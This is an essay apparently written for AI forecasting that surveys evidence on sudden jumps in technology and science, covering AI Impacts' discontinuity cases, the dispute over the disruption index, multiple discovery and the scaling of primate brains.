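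Missiles also caused a jump in speed because a ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight and can go far only if it starts fast. Grace estimates that the shortest Atlantic crossing would take about 7,000 knots, when the fastest aircraft in the series had flown at 288. The first missile with enough range was therefore bound to break the speed record by a huge margin. She points out that someone plotting rocket speeds could have predicted this.

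Other jumps seem to have happened mainly because somebody was willing to pay for them. Brunel's Great Eastern never filled its cargo holds, and nobody built a larger ship for about forty years. The Paris Gun, which the German army used to shell Paris from 75 miles away in the First World War, sent its shells 25 miles up. It was inaccurate, carried a small payload and wore out its barrels, and its purpose was to frighten people. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building.

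The other cases are harder to classify. Telegraphs already worked on land, and the difficulty was laying a cable across an ocean and keeping it working. The businessman Cyrus Field led all five attempts and repeatedly raised the money. The designer of the George Washington Bridge relied on an unconfirmed theory that longer decks need less stiffening, but the bridge also joined New York to New Jersey, where a very long span was unusually valuable. Stone building on the scale of Djoser's pyramid was also new, so one could reasonably call it a new method.

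On this sorting, only two of the ten jumps clearly depended on new physics, and a generous count might reach four. So the claim that large jumps *need* new fundamental ideas looks wrong, at least for these metrics. Its defenders could reply that aeroplanes, rockets and telegraphs were all new ideas once. That is true, but counting such ideas makes the claim much less useful to forecasters, because the idea may come decades before the jump, and ordinary engineering then moves the technology towards a threshold that people can see.

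The wider set of trends also suggests that new science is not the main source of jumps. AI Impacts separated measures of basic physical quantities, such as the energy of particle accelerators, from measures of products, such as the size of ships. If new science were the main source, the physical measures should have the most jumps. But the 16 trends in product features, meaning qualities that are good to have but are not the main point of the product, averaged 4.6 jumps each, counting the less clear ones. The other 22 trends averaged 0.7. The Paris Gun fits this pattern, since its builders gave up nearly everything else for distance.

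New principles also arrived without jumps. Engineers replaced copper with optical fibre in the cables under the Atlantic, and total capacity kept rising smoothly. Penicillin made no visible jump in American deaths from syphilis, partly because doctors already had a fairly effective drug, though a horrible one to take. (The two AI trends in the study, chess and image recognition, had no jump of ten years either.)

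### Fission

Nuclear weapons remain the best example for people who expect the greatest gains to come from ideas that nobody can foresee, although people foresaw different parts of the weapons' development at different times.

The novelist H. G. Wells wrote about "atomic bombs" in 1914, after reading about radioactivity. He foresaw the effect in outline but had no idea how to produce it. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the most eminent nuclear physicist of his day, said in a speech that anyone who looked to the transformation of atoms for power was talking "moonshine". He had a good reason. Experimenters could break up light atoms by firing protons at them, but nearly all the protons missed, so the experiments used far more energy than they released.

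Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in London, read about the speech and soon thought of a way round the problem. Neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before, have no electric charge, so they can enter a nucleus easily. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each could set off another nucleus, and the reaction would keep growing. Szilard applied for a patent in 1934. He didn't know which element would behave like this, and over the next few years he failed to find one.

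The answer was uranium, which physicists had already been bombarding with neutrons. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome did so in 1934 and thought it had made new, heavier elements. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that the nucleus might instead have broken into large pieces, but hardly anyone followed this up. In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. A barium atom has little more than half the mass of a uranium atom. Within weeks, Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two, and by the spring of 1939 several groups had shown that it releases spare neutrons when it splits. The United States tested the first bomb on 16 July 1945, less than seven years after Hahn and Strassmann's result.

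Fission was arguably not a pure unknown unknown after 1934, since Noddack had described it in print. Szilard had also turned the practical problem into a known unknown, which was whether any element gives off more neutrons than it absorbs. A physicist who knew of his idea in 1937 could have estimated the probability that one does. Popper's argument rules out a full description of fission before anyone had conceived of it, but not an estimate like this. Few people could have made the estimate, because Szilard kept his patent secret. Nobody could have foreseen the jump by studying explosives, which had improved slowly for a thousand years with no sign of it.

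A new principle often starts out barely ahead of the old one. The first jet-propelled cars, for instance, were not much faster than the best cars with piston engines. The first nuclear bomb, however, was far more powerful than earlier bombs, and Grace (2015), in *What’s up with nuclear weapons?*, offers two guesses as to why. One is that nuclear reactions release roughly a hundred thousand times as much energy per kilogram as chemical reactions, with a wide gap between the weakest nuclear source and the strongest chemical one. The other is that a nuclear explosion needs a critical mass, the minimum amount of material that can keep a chain reaction going, so engineers could not start with a weak bomb and improve it.

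A reader of Grace's article objected to the second reason. The United States later built a nuclear weapon, the Davy Crockett, with a yield of only about 10 tons of TNT, so small nuclear explosions are possible. But it was still far more powerful per kilogram than any chemical explosive, and nobody in the exchange knew whether a weak bomb would have been easier to make in 1945. The gap in energy therefore seems the safer explanation.

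Spending also makes this case harder to classify. The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, cost around 23 billion dollars at 2018 prices. Grace guesses that the money brought the bomb sooner but had little to do with how powerful it was.

Some writers on AI, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, compare a sudden gain in intelligence to a pile of uranium, which does almost nothing as people add to it and then, past a certain point, becomes extremely reactive. Grace (2015) points out in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that this analogy is unrelated to the jump in explosive power. The pile crosses a threshold in a single process whose physics its builders understood, so it can't be evidence that sudden gains come from unforeseen discoveries.

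### Superconductors that theory seemed to forbid

A superconductor is a material that loses all its electrical resistance below a certain temperature. In 1911 physicists discovered that mercury becomes one below 4.2 kelvin (about −269°C), and they then slowly found others that worked at warmer temperatures. In 1957 three physicists successfully explained superconductivity with what is now called BCS theory, which their colleagues understood to rule out superconductors much above 30 kelvin.

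Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller gave up on the usual alloys in 1983 and turned to ceramic oxides containing copper. In 1986 one of their materials became superconducting at about 35 kelvin. A year later a related compound, YBa₂Cu₃O₇, did so at about 93.

The record had risen from about 4 to 35 kelvin in 75 years, or 0.41 kelvin a year. At that rate, the next 58 kelvin would have taken about 141 years. They took one year, so the jump put the record about 140 years ahead of its earlier trend.

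On a strict reading, the conceptual surprise and the large jump were separate events even in this case. The 1986 material exceeded the supposed limit, but it was only 26 years ahead of a fairly uneven trend, and Grace doesn't count that jump as robust. The large jump came from a rapid search among similar materials, which was incremental work once researchers knew where to look. The search didn't require them to understand why these ceramics superconduct, which physicists were still debating decades later.

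Unlike the people who had never conceived of the wheel, physicists in both fields knew that energy from the nucleus or a warmer superconductor would matter. Many of them had a respectable reason to think it was impossible, but they were too confident in the limit. A forecaster can partly guard against this mistake by asking whether the theory behind a limit has been tested on the kind of thing that might break it. BCS theory had worked well for metals and alloys, but the material that broke the supposed limit was a ceramic.

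### What tends to happen around a major advance

After working on these cases, Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts described some regularities in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*. He says he has not checked them rigorously, and he limits them to advances that changed what people could do, which excludes most of the record ships and buildings.

The first is that the initial version of a new technology is almost always of little practical use. The telegraph cable of 1858 took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship, and the cable failed after about a month. Korzekwa's explanation is that reaching a milestone is easiest if you sacrifice everything else. Alcock and Brown, for example, crossed the ocean in a converted bomber by giving up its ability to carry bombs. People who try to make the first version practical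 are solving a harder problem, so someone who doesn't try may reach the milestone before them.

Nuclear weapons are his clearest exception. The material for a bomb was so scarce and expensive, and the war so urgent, that the engineers solved most of the practical problems before they tested anything. He contrasts the bomb with the laser, whose physical advantage over other lights was about as large as the bomb's over other explosives. Building another laser was cheap, so nobody needed to get the first one right, and it wasn't very useful. If this explanation is correct, we should expect some warning before a new method becomes important, unless each attempt costs so much that people won't build a crude version.

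Progress often speeds up after a major advance. In 1945 the best explosive was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, and by 1960 the ratio was 5 million. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before a major advance and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterward. Across the whole study, Grace found fifteen trends with a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of these at least one such change coincided with a jump. Her count was quick, but if it holds up, a jump is a reason to expect further fast progress rather than a return to the old pace. Korzekwa acknowledges that computer hardware is a counterexample, because it improved smoothly through several changes of underlying technology.

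He also finds that lesser-known advances usually come shortly before the famous one. Lasers are famous for their intensity, but fifteen to twenty years before the first laser, Manhattan Project engineers made extremely bright flashes by setting off explosives in argon.

Finally, experts tend to disagree about which methods will work until one of them does. Alexander Fleming, the discoverer of penicillin, insisted it was suitable only for infections on the surface of the body, while Howard Florey and Ernst Chain developed it as an injection. But they agreed that the mould produced a substance that killed bacteria. Korzekwa's impression is that such researchers "mostly knew what they didn't know". In this report's terms, they were working on known unknowns, so a forecaster could have asked them for odds.

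One critic pointed out that Korzekwa's study, the source of these examples, drew heavily on technologies suspected of jumping, so its patterns may not apply to computers, guns or mobile phones. Korzekwa thought this was basically right, though he noted that his cases included penicillin, which had turned out not to be a jump.

### How common jumps are

Estimating how often technologies jump requires a list that wasn't compiled with jumps in mind. The forecaster Nuño Sempere took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology. He read briefly about each and judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably hadn't. He called the discontinuity big for 12 of the 50 technologies, or 24 per cent.

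He then guessed that a third of the big ones would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, leaving 4 out of 50, and rounded this up to a 10 per cent chance that a technology ever has a large, robust jump. For technologies that do, he measured the time to the jump from 1750, or from the technology's beginning if that was later. The average was 88 years, which implies about a 1 per cent chance each year. Multiplying the 10 per cent by the 1 per cent gives a 0.1 per cent chance each year for a technology picked at random.

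AI Impacts' average for its own trends is also about 0.1 per cent a year, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because some of those trends stretch back thousands of years, when data were poor and progress slow, whereas Sempere mostly counted from 1750. His guess of one third is also close to the 32 per cent that AI Impacts found. The eight technologies in both studies provide a partial check on his guess. Sempere thought that seven of them plausibly had big jumps, while AI Impacts had found jumps in three, all large and robust.

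The main weakness of Sempere's estimate is that it depends on one person's impressions, and he suspected that he saw too many jumps. A list of technologies from Wikipedia may also favour dramatic successes. Finally, a technology is broader than a single trend. Robotics, for example, has hundreds of metrics, so it would be surprising if none had ever jumped.

The chance of seeing a large jump depends heavily on how many trends one is concerned about. At 0.1 per cent a year, a particular trend has about a 1 per cent chance of a large jump in the next decade. Across a hundred independent trends with the same rate, the chance of at least one jump in the decade is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Real trends are not independent, so the true figure could be a good deal lower. Still, it may be right to expect a jump soon in at least one of many trends, even though jumps in any particular trend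 are rare.

### Whether the choice of metric decides the answer

The commenter who complained that people can hide real jumps by choosing the metric was thinking of nuclear weapons. AI Impacts estimated that an additional bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT it could replace, while TNT itself cost about $10,500 per ton, both in 2014 prices, so the bomb was not an advance on that measure. The commenter argued that if the thesis is only that *some* smooth metric exists for every invention, nothing could refute it, and it is therefore uninformative.

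He recommended studying the physics instead. Early in the twentieth century, people could have used measurements of atomic masses, but not a graph of explosives, to estimate roughly how much energy a uranium nucleus would release if it split. Korzekwa answered that he was describing what usually happens, not proposing a law, and that he thought one could see why nuclear weapons were different.

The criticism is right about the weak thesis, but AI Impacts' method was not designed to defend it. The researchers used a fixed rule to extend each trend and reported the results, including ten large jumps. As the seltzer deliveries show, a free choice of metric can produce jumps as easily as remove them. The physicist's approach is also limited, because atomic masses showed how much energy atoms contained but not whether anyone could extract it. Rutherford knew the physics as well as anyone and was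 still wrong about whether it could be extracted.

Another critic asked whose point of view the metric represents. Progress in ships might look continuous to a British naval engineer, but Japan in the 1850s had been largely closed to the outside world for two centuries, and to people there the steamships appeared suddenly. Many decisions depend on whether the people affected have time to respond, and a graph drawn later by specialists may not show this.

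Disagreements of this kind carry over into arguments about AI. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that prominent debates about AI's future are best understood as philosophical disagreements over the history and future of technological change, rather than objective disagreements over the technology itself. That seems too pessimistic if people agree on a metric before they look at the data. Two people who disagree about whether AI progress is "discontinuous" can still bet on next year's score on a particular test, or on how much compute it will take to reach a given score.

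## What counts of discoveries, papers and citations show

AI Impacts began with technologies that people already suspected had advanced in sudden jumps. Researchers who study science statistically try to avoid this kind of selection by counting every discovery or paper of a certain type. They have used these counts to study whether science advances by revolutions, whether it is running out of new ideas, and how often discoveries surprise the people who make them.

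### Krauss's test of Kuhn

Alexander Krauss, in *Debunking revolutionary paradigm shifts* (2024), tested Kuhn's account of science on over 750 major discoveries. He describes them as all the discoveries that won Nobel Prizes plus the major ones that did not. Such Science's *Is the Scientific Method as Crucial as We Believe?* reports that a related study Krauss published the same year covered 761 discoveries, 533 prizewinning and 228 others.

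Krauss treated complete abandonment as the sign of a paradigm shift. He found that scientists have not completely abandoned any major field, such as chemistry or computer science, or any major method used across fields, such as statistics or X-ray methods. They have abandoned only 1 per cent of the discoveries he studied, or roughly eight. He concluded that science is mainly cumulative.

This coding would miss much of what Kuhn meant. Kuhn counted the discovery of X-rays as a revolution for physicists who worked on radiation, while Krauss counts X-ray methods as evidence of continuity because scientists still use them. Both descriptions are accurate, because in a revolution researchers give up the old idea and the new one goes on the list of great discoveries. A count of how many great discoveries scientists later abandoned therefore mostly measures how well the new ideas last. Kuhn also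 said that a new paradigm may replace only part of the old one, so complete abandonment is a stricter test than his.

Nobel Prizes probably add to the problem, since committees try to reward results that will last. Some prizes are also hard to record as a single discovery that physicists either kept or abandoned. Enrico Fermi won the 1938 physics prize partly for new radioactive elements, some of which turned out to be fragments of split uranium, and partly for showing that slow neutrons cause nuclear reactions, which physicists still accept.

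*Science of science* makes an argument similar to Krauss's but allows that Kuhn's account may seem to fit the theories of physics from Aristotle to Newton to Einstein. This more limited claim is easier to accept, but it leaves open where revolutionary science begins in other fields. Casadevall and Fang (2016), in *Revolutionary Science*, suggest that there may be no clear boundary. They compared several famous revolutions, including the germ theory of disease and plate tectonics, and found no common structure and no easy way to separate revolutionary science from normal science.

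Even if Krauss is right, knowledge can be cumulative, building up without losses, and still arrive in a few large pieces. Chemists and physicists kept nearly all their earlier methods after the discovery of nuclear fission, so the discovery would look cumulative on this test, yet it made possible one of the largest jumps that AI Impacts found.

### New tools and unplanned findings

Krauss thinks that new methods and tools drive science forward. In *New scientific fields are triggered by powerful new methods* (2025), he traced the origins of more than 350 fields to the methods and tools that made them possible. Of the major discoveries he examined in *Predictable serendipity* (2026), about one in six were reported as serendipitous, meaning that the researchers found something they weren't looking for. These discoveries tended to happen soon after somebody first used a powerful new tool. An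 improved microscope revealed cells, for example, and a new spectrograph revealed the first planet outside the solar system. Krauss argues that other researchers with the same tools could have made the same discoveries.

Incremental improvement can expose something nobody knew to look for. People improved microscope lenses without having the concept of a cell, and the better lenses eventually let somebody see one. New concepts may therefore result from incremental work, which makes it harder to treat the two as rival explanations of progress.

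Krauss adds that new methods can help to predict discoveries, but he starts with successful discoveries and works back to the tools behind them. A forecaster needs to know how often new tools lead to discoveries. Suppose that a hundred major discoveries all followed new tools. A new tool would be a strong sign of a coming discovery if researchers had built two hundred such tools, but a weak one if they had built ten thousand. Similarly, the figure of one in six is the share of famous discoveries that involved a reported accident, so we can learn little from it about how often a funded project produces something nobody planned.

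Radio astronomy began when Karl Jansky, looking for the source of interference on telephone links, detected radio waves from space. Kellermann (2009), in *The exploration of the unknown*, says the discoveries that followed produced eight Nobel Prize winners. He says that the designers of big telescopes have invariably failed to predict what their telescopes would become known for. He expects the same of the next generation of telescopes and recommends making them flexible enough to investigate surprises. His account is a radio astronomer's impression of his own field rather than a count, but it describes a kind of foresight that Popper's argument allows, in which a funding agency can reasonably expect a powerful new telescope to find something unplanned without having any idea what.

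Scientists are also publishing more about methods. *The Rising Dominance of Methods Across Science* (Krauss, Rosenfeld and Bornmann, 2026) used a machine-learning program to classify over 3 million papers by whether their main contribution was a new method. The share of methods papers rose from about 20 per cent in 1980 to 40 per cent in 2019, with the sharpest increase around 1990, when computers were spreading through laboratories. If new tools lead to surprises, this is some reason to expect surprises to continue. But the count gives a slightly better statistical routine the same weight as DNA sequencing, so we can't infer that the number of *powerful* new tools has doubled.

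### The disruption index

Other researchers try to measure how far a paper breaks with earlier work by looking at who cites it. Their main tool is the disruption index, also known as the CD index. It sorts later papers into three groups:

- *F* is the number that cite the paper but none of its references.
- *B* is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references.
- *R* is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself.

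The index is then (*F* − *B*) / (*F* + *B* + *R*), which runs from −1 to 1. Suppose a new paper cites two older ones. Over the next five years, six papers cite only the new one, two cite it together with an older one, and four cite only the older ones. The new paper scores (6 − 2) / (6 + 2 + 4), or about 0.33. If two papers had cited only the new one and six had cited it together with an older one, it would have scored about −0.33. The idea is that when later researchers cite a paper but not its sources, the paper has made those sources less relevant.

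Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* in 2023 that the average disruptiveness scores of papers and patents had been falling for decades. They studied 45 million papers from 1945 to 2010 and 3.9 million patents from 1976 to 2010. All three also contributed to *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an inventory of 105 studies on the subject.

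Park, Leahey and Funk also found that the absolute number of highly disruptive works had stayed stable, although many people took the decline as a sign that science was running out of new ideas. If a field grows from 1,000 papers a year to 10,000 but still produces 20 highly disruptive ones a year, their share drops from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent. Someone who expects more breakthroughs in AI can cite the steady number, though a sceptic can reply that each breakthrough in this example takes ten times as many papers as before.

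### The dispute over missing references

A paper with no references gets the index's maximum score of 1 if any paper cites it, because *B* and *R* are both zero. If the reference list of the battery paper above were missing from a database, all eight papers that cite it would fall into group *F*, and its score would rise from 0.33 to 1.

Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, argue that errors of this kind produced the decline. They found that a bug in plotting software had omitted 972,161 papers with a score of 1 from the original study's histogram, although the averages still included them. When they removed these papers from the averages, the decline for papers almost disappeared and the one for patents became much smaller. In a second database, SciSciNet, 97 per cent of the papers that scored 1 had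 no recorded references. They checked a random 100 of these papers and found that 93 did have references in the original document. On their account, the average fell mostly because databases got better at recording references.

The papers that scored 1 were about 4.3 per cent of the original sample, so they added about 0.043 to the average score. Park and his co-authors report an average of 0.040. If both figures describe the same papers, the papers that scored below 1 average slightly less than zero, so even a modest change in the share of papers scoring 1 will move the overall average a lot.

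Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that some important papers do cite nothing, such as the 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on quantum entanglement. They also challenged the critics' data, saying that about 20 per cent of the SciSciNet papers they could check were not research. These included millions of editorials and similar items, 456 *For Dummies* guides and the *Captain Underpants* children's books. Web of Science, the database behind the original result, contained 48 of the 100 papers the critics had looked up, and had recorded the references correctly for 45 of those 48.

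Their best evidence is that a decline remains after they remove the papers without references. Using the critics' preferred data, they found that average disruptiveness fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. On the same scale, women's share of research teams rose by 13.6 points and team size rose by 28. They also ran the original data through the critics' statistical model, which treats papers without references separately. The predicted score still fell by 0.082, nearly as much as the difference between an average paper and one that won a Nobel Prize.

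The two groups also disagree about a simulation that shuffles all the citations at random but keeps the number each paper makes and receives. Holst and colleagues found that the average score falls almost as much in the shuffled network as in the real one, which suggests that the decline has little to do with what scientists choose to cite. Park and colleagues reply that shuffling leaves *R* almost unchanged, so the averages are bound to look alike. They prefer a version of the index without *R*, which falls in the real network but stays flat in the shuffled one.

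The flat line is weak evidence, however, because it would be flat whether or not the real decline was an artefact. After shuffling, hardly any paper cites both a given paper and one of its references, so *B* is close to zero and (*F* − *B*) / (*F* + *B*) stays close to 1 in every period. The fall in the real network might still come partly from longer reference lists, which make a later paper more likely to cite both.

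*Nature* published the critique and the reply on 12 August 2026, according to INSEAD, the business school where Park works. In their 2024 title, the critics called the artefacts "the hidden drivers" of the decline, but they softened this to "can partially drive" in the published title, as given in an announcement by their university, VUB (2026). Park and colleagues do not accept the weaker claim either.

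Most of the 105 studies in the inventory report a decline, including some that don't use citations, such as studies of car models and Japanese woodblock prints. But many of the studies apply the same index to the same few databases, so their results aren't fully independent. The inventory also counts the critics' own paper as evidence of decline because the paper's statistical tables show one. Some of the decline is probably real, but how much is still in dispute.

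### Whether a high score means a breakthrough

A real decline in the index would matter less if the index doesn't track new ideas. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, show that it mostly measures whether a paper displaces its own best-known source. They derive an approximation:

*D* ≈ *d* / (1 + 2.5 × *M* / *C*)

Here *D* is the index, *C* is the number of citations the paper receives, *M* is the number its most-cited reference receives, and *d* is (*F* − *B*) / (*F* + *B*). A paper with 100 citations that builds on a classic with 1,000 scores only 1 / (1 + 25), or about 0.04, even if no later paper cites it together with any of its references, so that *d* is 1. To score highly, it would have to become far more cited than the classic. Something similar happened when Watson and Crick's paper on the double helix became far more cited than a paper by Pauling and Corey, which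 had wrongly proposed that DNA has three strands.

Important papers can therefore get low disruption scores if researchers keep using earlier work. In The New World, Philip Ball points out that the 2021 paper on predicting protein structures with AI, which led to a Nobel Prize in 2024, would count as hardly disruptive. High scores can also mislead. *Is science really running out of disruption?* (2026) describes a study by Jens Newig and thirteen co-authors, who found that high scores in the social sciences usually come from relabelled ideas, missing citations or subfields that ignore each other.

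Bornmann, Haunschild and colleagues (2026), in *Revolutionary discoveries and the disruption index*, note that even studies of Nobel-winning papers have reached conflicting results on whether those papers are unusually disruptive. They plan to test the index against scientists' judgement. They will ask 18,139 immunologists to read how isotopes and atomic numbers changed chemists' idea of an element, and then to name a revolutionary discovery in immunology. They expect about 2.8 per cent, or roughly 500 people, to reply. If the papers the respondents name score no higher than ordinary ones, it would be hard to keep treating the index as a measure of Kuhn's revolutions.

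The inventory by Wu and colleagues includes two studies of AI. In one, the average disruptiveness of about 646,000 papers fell from 1950 to 2014 and then rose as deep learning took over. In the other, AI patents became less disruptive over the past two decades. The rise after 2014 makes sense if the index measures displacement, because researchers were switching to deep learning and citing older methods less. The rise doesn't show that the ideas behind deep learning were new in 2014, and the main ones were already decades old.

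### Hanson's citation test

Robin Hanson has proposed a different use for citations. He thinks AI progress is about as lumpy as progress elsewhere, and in a 2018 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he described evidence that could change his mind.

Fields differ in how much their researchers cite, but dividing each paper's citations by the average for its field and year gives nearly the same distribution in most disciplines. If, say, one physics paper in 200 gets more than ten times the average, about the same share of economics papers would too. Hanson argues that bigger advances get more citations, so a field with unusually large advances should have an unusually unequal distribution. If AI research depended much more on a few large advances than other research does, perhaps one AI paper in 50 would pass ten times the average. He expected citations in recent machine learning to be distributed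 much as they are in other fields.

Hanson himself noted that the test could fail if citations depend on an advance's rank in its field rather than its size. The three best advances might be worth 100, 10 and 1 in one field, and 3, 2 and 1 in another. If researchers in both fields gave the best paper 1,000 citations, the second 500 and the third 300, the two citation curves would be the same. Hanson thought it would be surprising if citations worked this way, and wanted clear evidence that fields vary greatly in lumpiness before accepting that they do.

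It may be less surprising than he thought. The research he relied on explains the curve partly by the fact that papers with many citations tend to get more. If this tendency is similar in every field, it could produce similar curves whatever the sizes of the underlying advances. Papers are also cited because they are useful to other researchers, which doesn't always mean they are large advances. According to Bornmann and colleagues, the most cited paper in history, by Lowry and three co-authors, describes a way to measure protein and has more than 355,000 citations.

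A commenter on Hanson's post pointed out that the first nuclear bomb depended on many small improvements, none of which produced a working bomb on its own. Together they raised the yield from zero to 22 kilotons of TNT, yet citations to the papers about them might have looked ordinary. So an unusual citation curve for AI would be some evidence that research is lumpy, but an ordinary one would be little evidence about whether capabilities might jump. Hanson also suggested comparing how unequal the value of patents is in different fields, which would come closer to measuring the size of advances.

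### Discoveries that several people made

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas asked whether inventions are inevitable, since different people have often made the same one independently. Robert Merton later collected 264 cases of multiple discovery. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) quotes his conclusion that single discoveries are the exception that needs explaining. It also quotes a doubt that the people credited with discovering the conservation of energy, a standard example of multiple discovery, all found the same thing.

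Dean Simonton spent a decade expanding the list to 1,434 cases. Li and colleagues tried to extend it further using citations. They took 12,564 influential papers with high disruption scores and looked for groups that had displaced the same earlier work. In 1936, for example, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing both built on Kurt Gödel's results about the limits of mathematical proof. Li and colleagues found that a few earlier works had many such successors and most had few, a pattern similar to that in Merton's and Simonton's lists. They concluded that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right intellectual conditions.

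That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because a list of multiple discoveries can't include an idea that was ready to be found but everybody missed. Merton's own mathematical model allows for many such misses. It assumes that many researchers each have a small, independent chance of success. If an average of one person would find a given idea, there is a 37 per cent chance that nobody does. Li and colleagues found that this model fits the data badly because some ideas have far more discoverers than it predicts, but that finding doesn't show how many ideas have none.

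The MIT Press Reader's *Is Discovery Inevitable or Serendipitous?* sets out the opposite view. Established scientists have their methods and questions, so their discoveries are more likely to be deliberate and predictable, while an unknown researcher may open up a new area of research. This seems plausible as an account of *who* makes surprising discoveries, but it doesn't show that nobody else would have made them a few years later.

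Multiple discoveries do suggest that an idea was ready, meaning that several people had the necessary knowledge and tools. If a discovery needed a unique genius, it would be a strange coincidence for two people to make it in the same year. But the date of a discovery can be very uncertain even when the idea is ready. Suppose ten teams are working on a problem, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of solving it each year. When a given team succeeds, there is a 37 per cent chance that at least one of the other nine will succeed in the same year, so coincidences will be common. Yet there is also a 13 per cent chance that all ten teams will fail for four years in a row, so even someone who knew all of these numbers couldn't name the year of the discovery.

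A real forecaster knows much less, and usually learns that an idea was ready to be discovered only after someone has discovered it. Fission was within reach for more than four years before Hahn and Strassmann's experiment, but an observer in 1937 could not have known whether the discovery was one year away or ten. Physicists discovered the spare neutrons released by fission within months of the experiment, and the timing of that discovery was much easier to predict because they already knew what to look for and had the equipment.

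### Which discoveries people expected

Aaron Clauset, Daniel Larremore and Roberta Sinatra surveyed what researchers can predict about discoveries in a 2017 essay in *Science*. They arranged 17 famous discoveries from unexpected to expected. The unexpected ones include penicillin, CRISPR gene editing and the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. The expected ones include the structure of DNA, the human genome sequence and gravitational waves. Clauset explains in *Prediction and its limits for scientific discovery* (2021) that expected discoveries grow out of accumulated theory and evidence and fit with other ideas, and that unexpected ones change how we understand the world or turn out to have new uses elsewhere.

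The ranking illustrates an idea and does not measure anything, and some of its entries depend on whose expectations we consider. The radio astronomers who detected the cosmic microwave background in the 1960s found it by accident, but two physicists had predicted it in 1948, so it was a known unknown to anyone who had read their work and taken it seriously.

By the early 1950s, several groups were trying to work out the structure of DNA, and they knew that the answer would matter. A discovery can therefore transform a field without being an unknown unknown. If human-level AI needs another large idea, many researchers might already be working on the right question.

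Clauset, Larremore and Sinatra asked whether anyone will eventually be able to predict important discoveries, such as Yoshinori Ohsumi's Nobel-winning work on how cells break down and recycle their own parts, and answered that we don't yet know. Researchers now have abundant data on citations, careers, grants and prizes, and their essay reports that many people believe these data can support more accurate predictions than expert opinion does. But the data mostly describe past work, so they are more likely to help a funder guess which researcher or paper will be influential than to reveal an idea that nobody has written down.

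Even when scientists know what they are looking for, they may not know when they will find it. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 and detected it in 2012. Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, and physicists first detected them in 2015. For most of the time in between, nobody could have given a reliable date for either discovery. The dates became much easier to estimate once governments had funded sensitive enough machines, because the main uncertainty was then how long these would take to build and run.

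## The evolution of human intelligence as evidence

The evolution of human intelligence is the only known case of a large, fast gain in general ability. People who expect AI to leap ahead and people who expect steady progress both cite it as evidence. They can do so because researchers disagree about what caused the gain. Our ancestors may have gained more of the abilities other primates have, a new kind of ability, or a way to build up knowledge over generations.

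### Brains and tools

*Complete sequencing of ape genomes* dates the split between the human and chimpanzee lines to between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago. Early hominins, the species on the human side of the split, had brains about the size of a chimpanzee's, which averages 405 millilitres. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Ian Tattersall, 2023) gives averages for later species: 446 millilitres for *Australopithecus afarensis* (3.9 to 3 million years ago), 959 for Asian *Homo erectus*, and 1,499 for *Homo sapiens* of the last ice age. The average for living people is 1,330.

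Our ancestors' brains grew from 450 to 1,350 millilitres over three million years, doubling every 1.9 million years on average. If a generation lasts 25 years, that is slightly less than 0.001% growth per generation. Tattersall thinks the growth was irregular and happened independently in at least three lines of *Homo*. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (*Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, 2024) analysed 285 skulls, allowing for body size and uncertainty about the family tree. They found that brains grew gradually within each species, and faster in the later ones.

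Technology advanced on a different schedule from brain size. Hominins with ape-sized brains were making stone tools before about 2.8 million years ago, and Tattersall finds no accompanying growth in their brains. Our species is around 300,000 years old, but people began to farm only about 12,000 years ago and to build steam engines about three centuries ago. Whether the gain looks sudden therefore depends on the measure, as with nuclear weapons. Brain volume grew slowly and has recently declined slightly, while a graph of what people can make is almost flat for millions of years and then nearly vertical.

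### A scaled-up primate brain

Elephants and whales can have brains up to six times as large as ours, so brain size alone doesn't easily explain human intelligence. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel's explanation is that a large brain may contain relatively few neurons. Textbooks put the number of neurons in the human brain at 100 billion, but when her group asked senior neuroscientists in 2007, none could name the original source.

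She and her colleague Roberto Lent had devised the isotropic fractionator, a method for counting neurons. *All brains are made of this* describes how researchers break up preserved brain tissue in a detergent solution, which destroys the cell membranes but leaves the nuclei intact. They suspend the nuclei in a known volume of liquid, count those in a small sample, and multiply to estimate the total. Each neuron has one nucleus, and a stain that marks only neurons shows what share of the nuclei came from them.

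Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, reports that brain mass scales with the number of neurons raised to the power of 1.55 in rodents and 1.056 in primates. Ten times as many neurons make a rodent brain about 35 times heavier, but a primate brain only about 11 times heavier. The capuchin monkey has 3.7 billion neurons in a 52-gram brain, while the capybara, a giant rodent, has 1.6 billion in a 75-gram brain. A rodent would need a 35-kilogram brain to have as many neurons as a person.

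Her group worked out the primate rule without using human data, so the human brain is a test of it. The table compares the predictions for a brain of 1.5 kilograms with the actual human counts.

| Neurons | Rodent rule | Primate rule | Human brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain | 12 billion | 93 billion | 86 billion |
| Cerebral cortex | 2 billion | 25 billion | 16 billion |
| Cerebellum | 10 billion | 61 billion | 69 billion |

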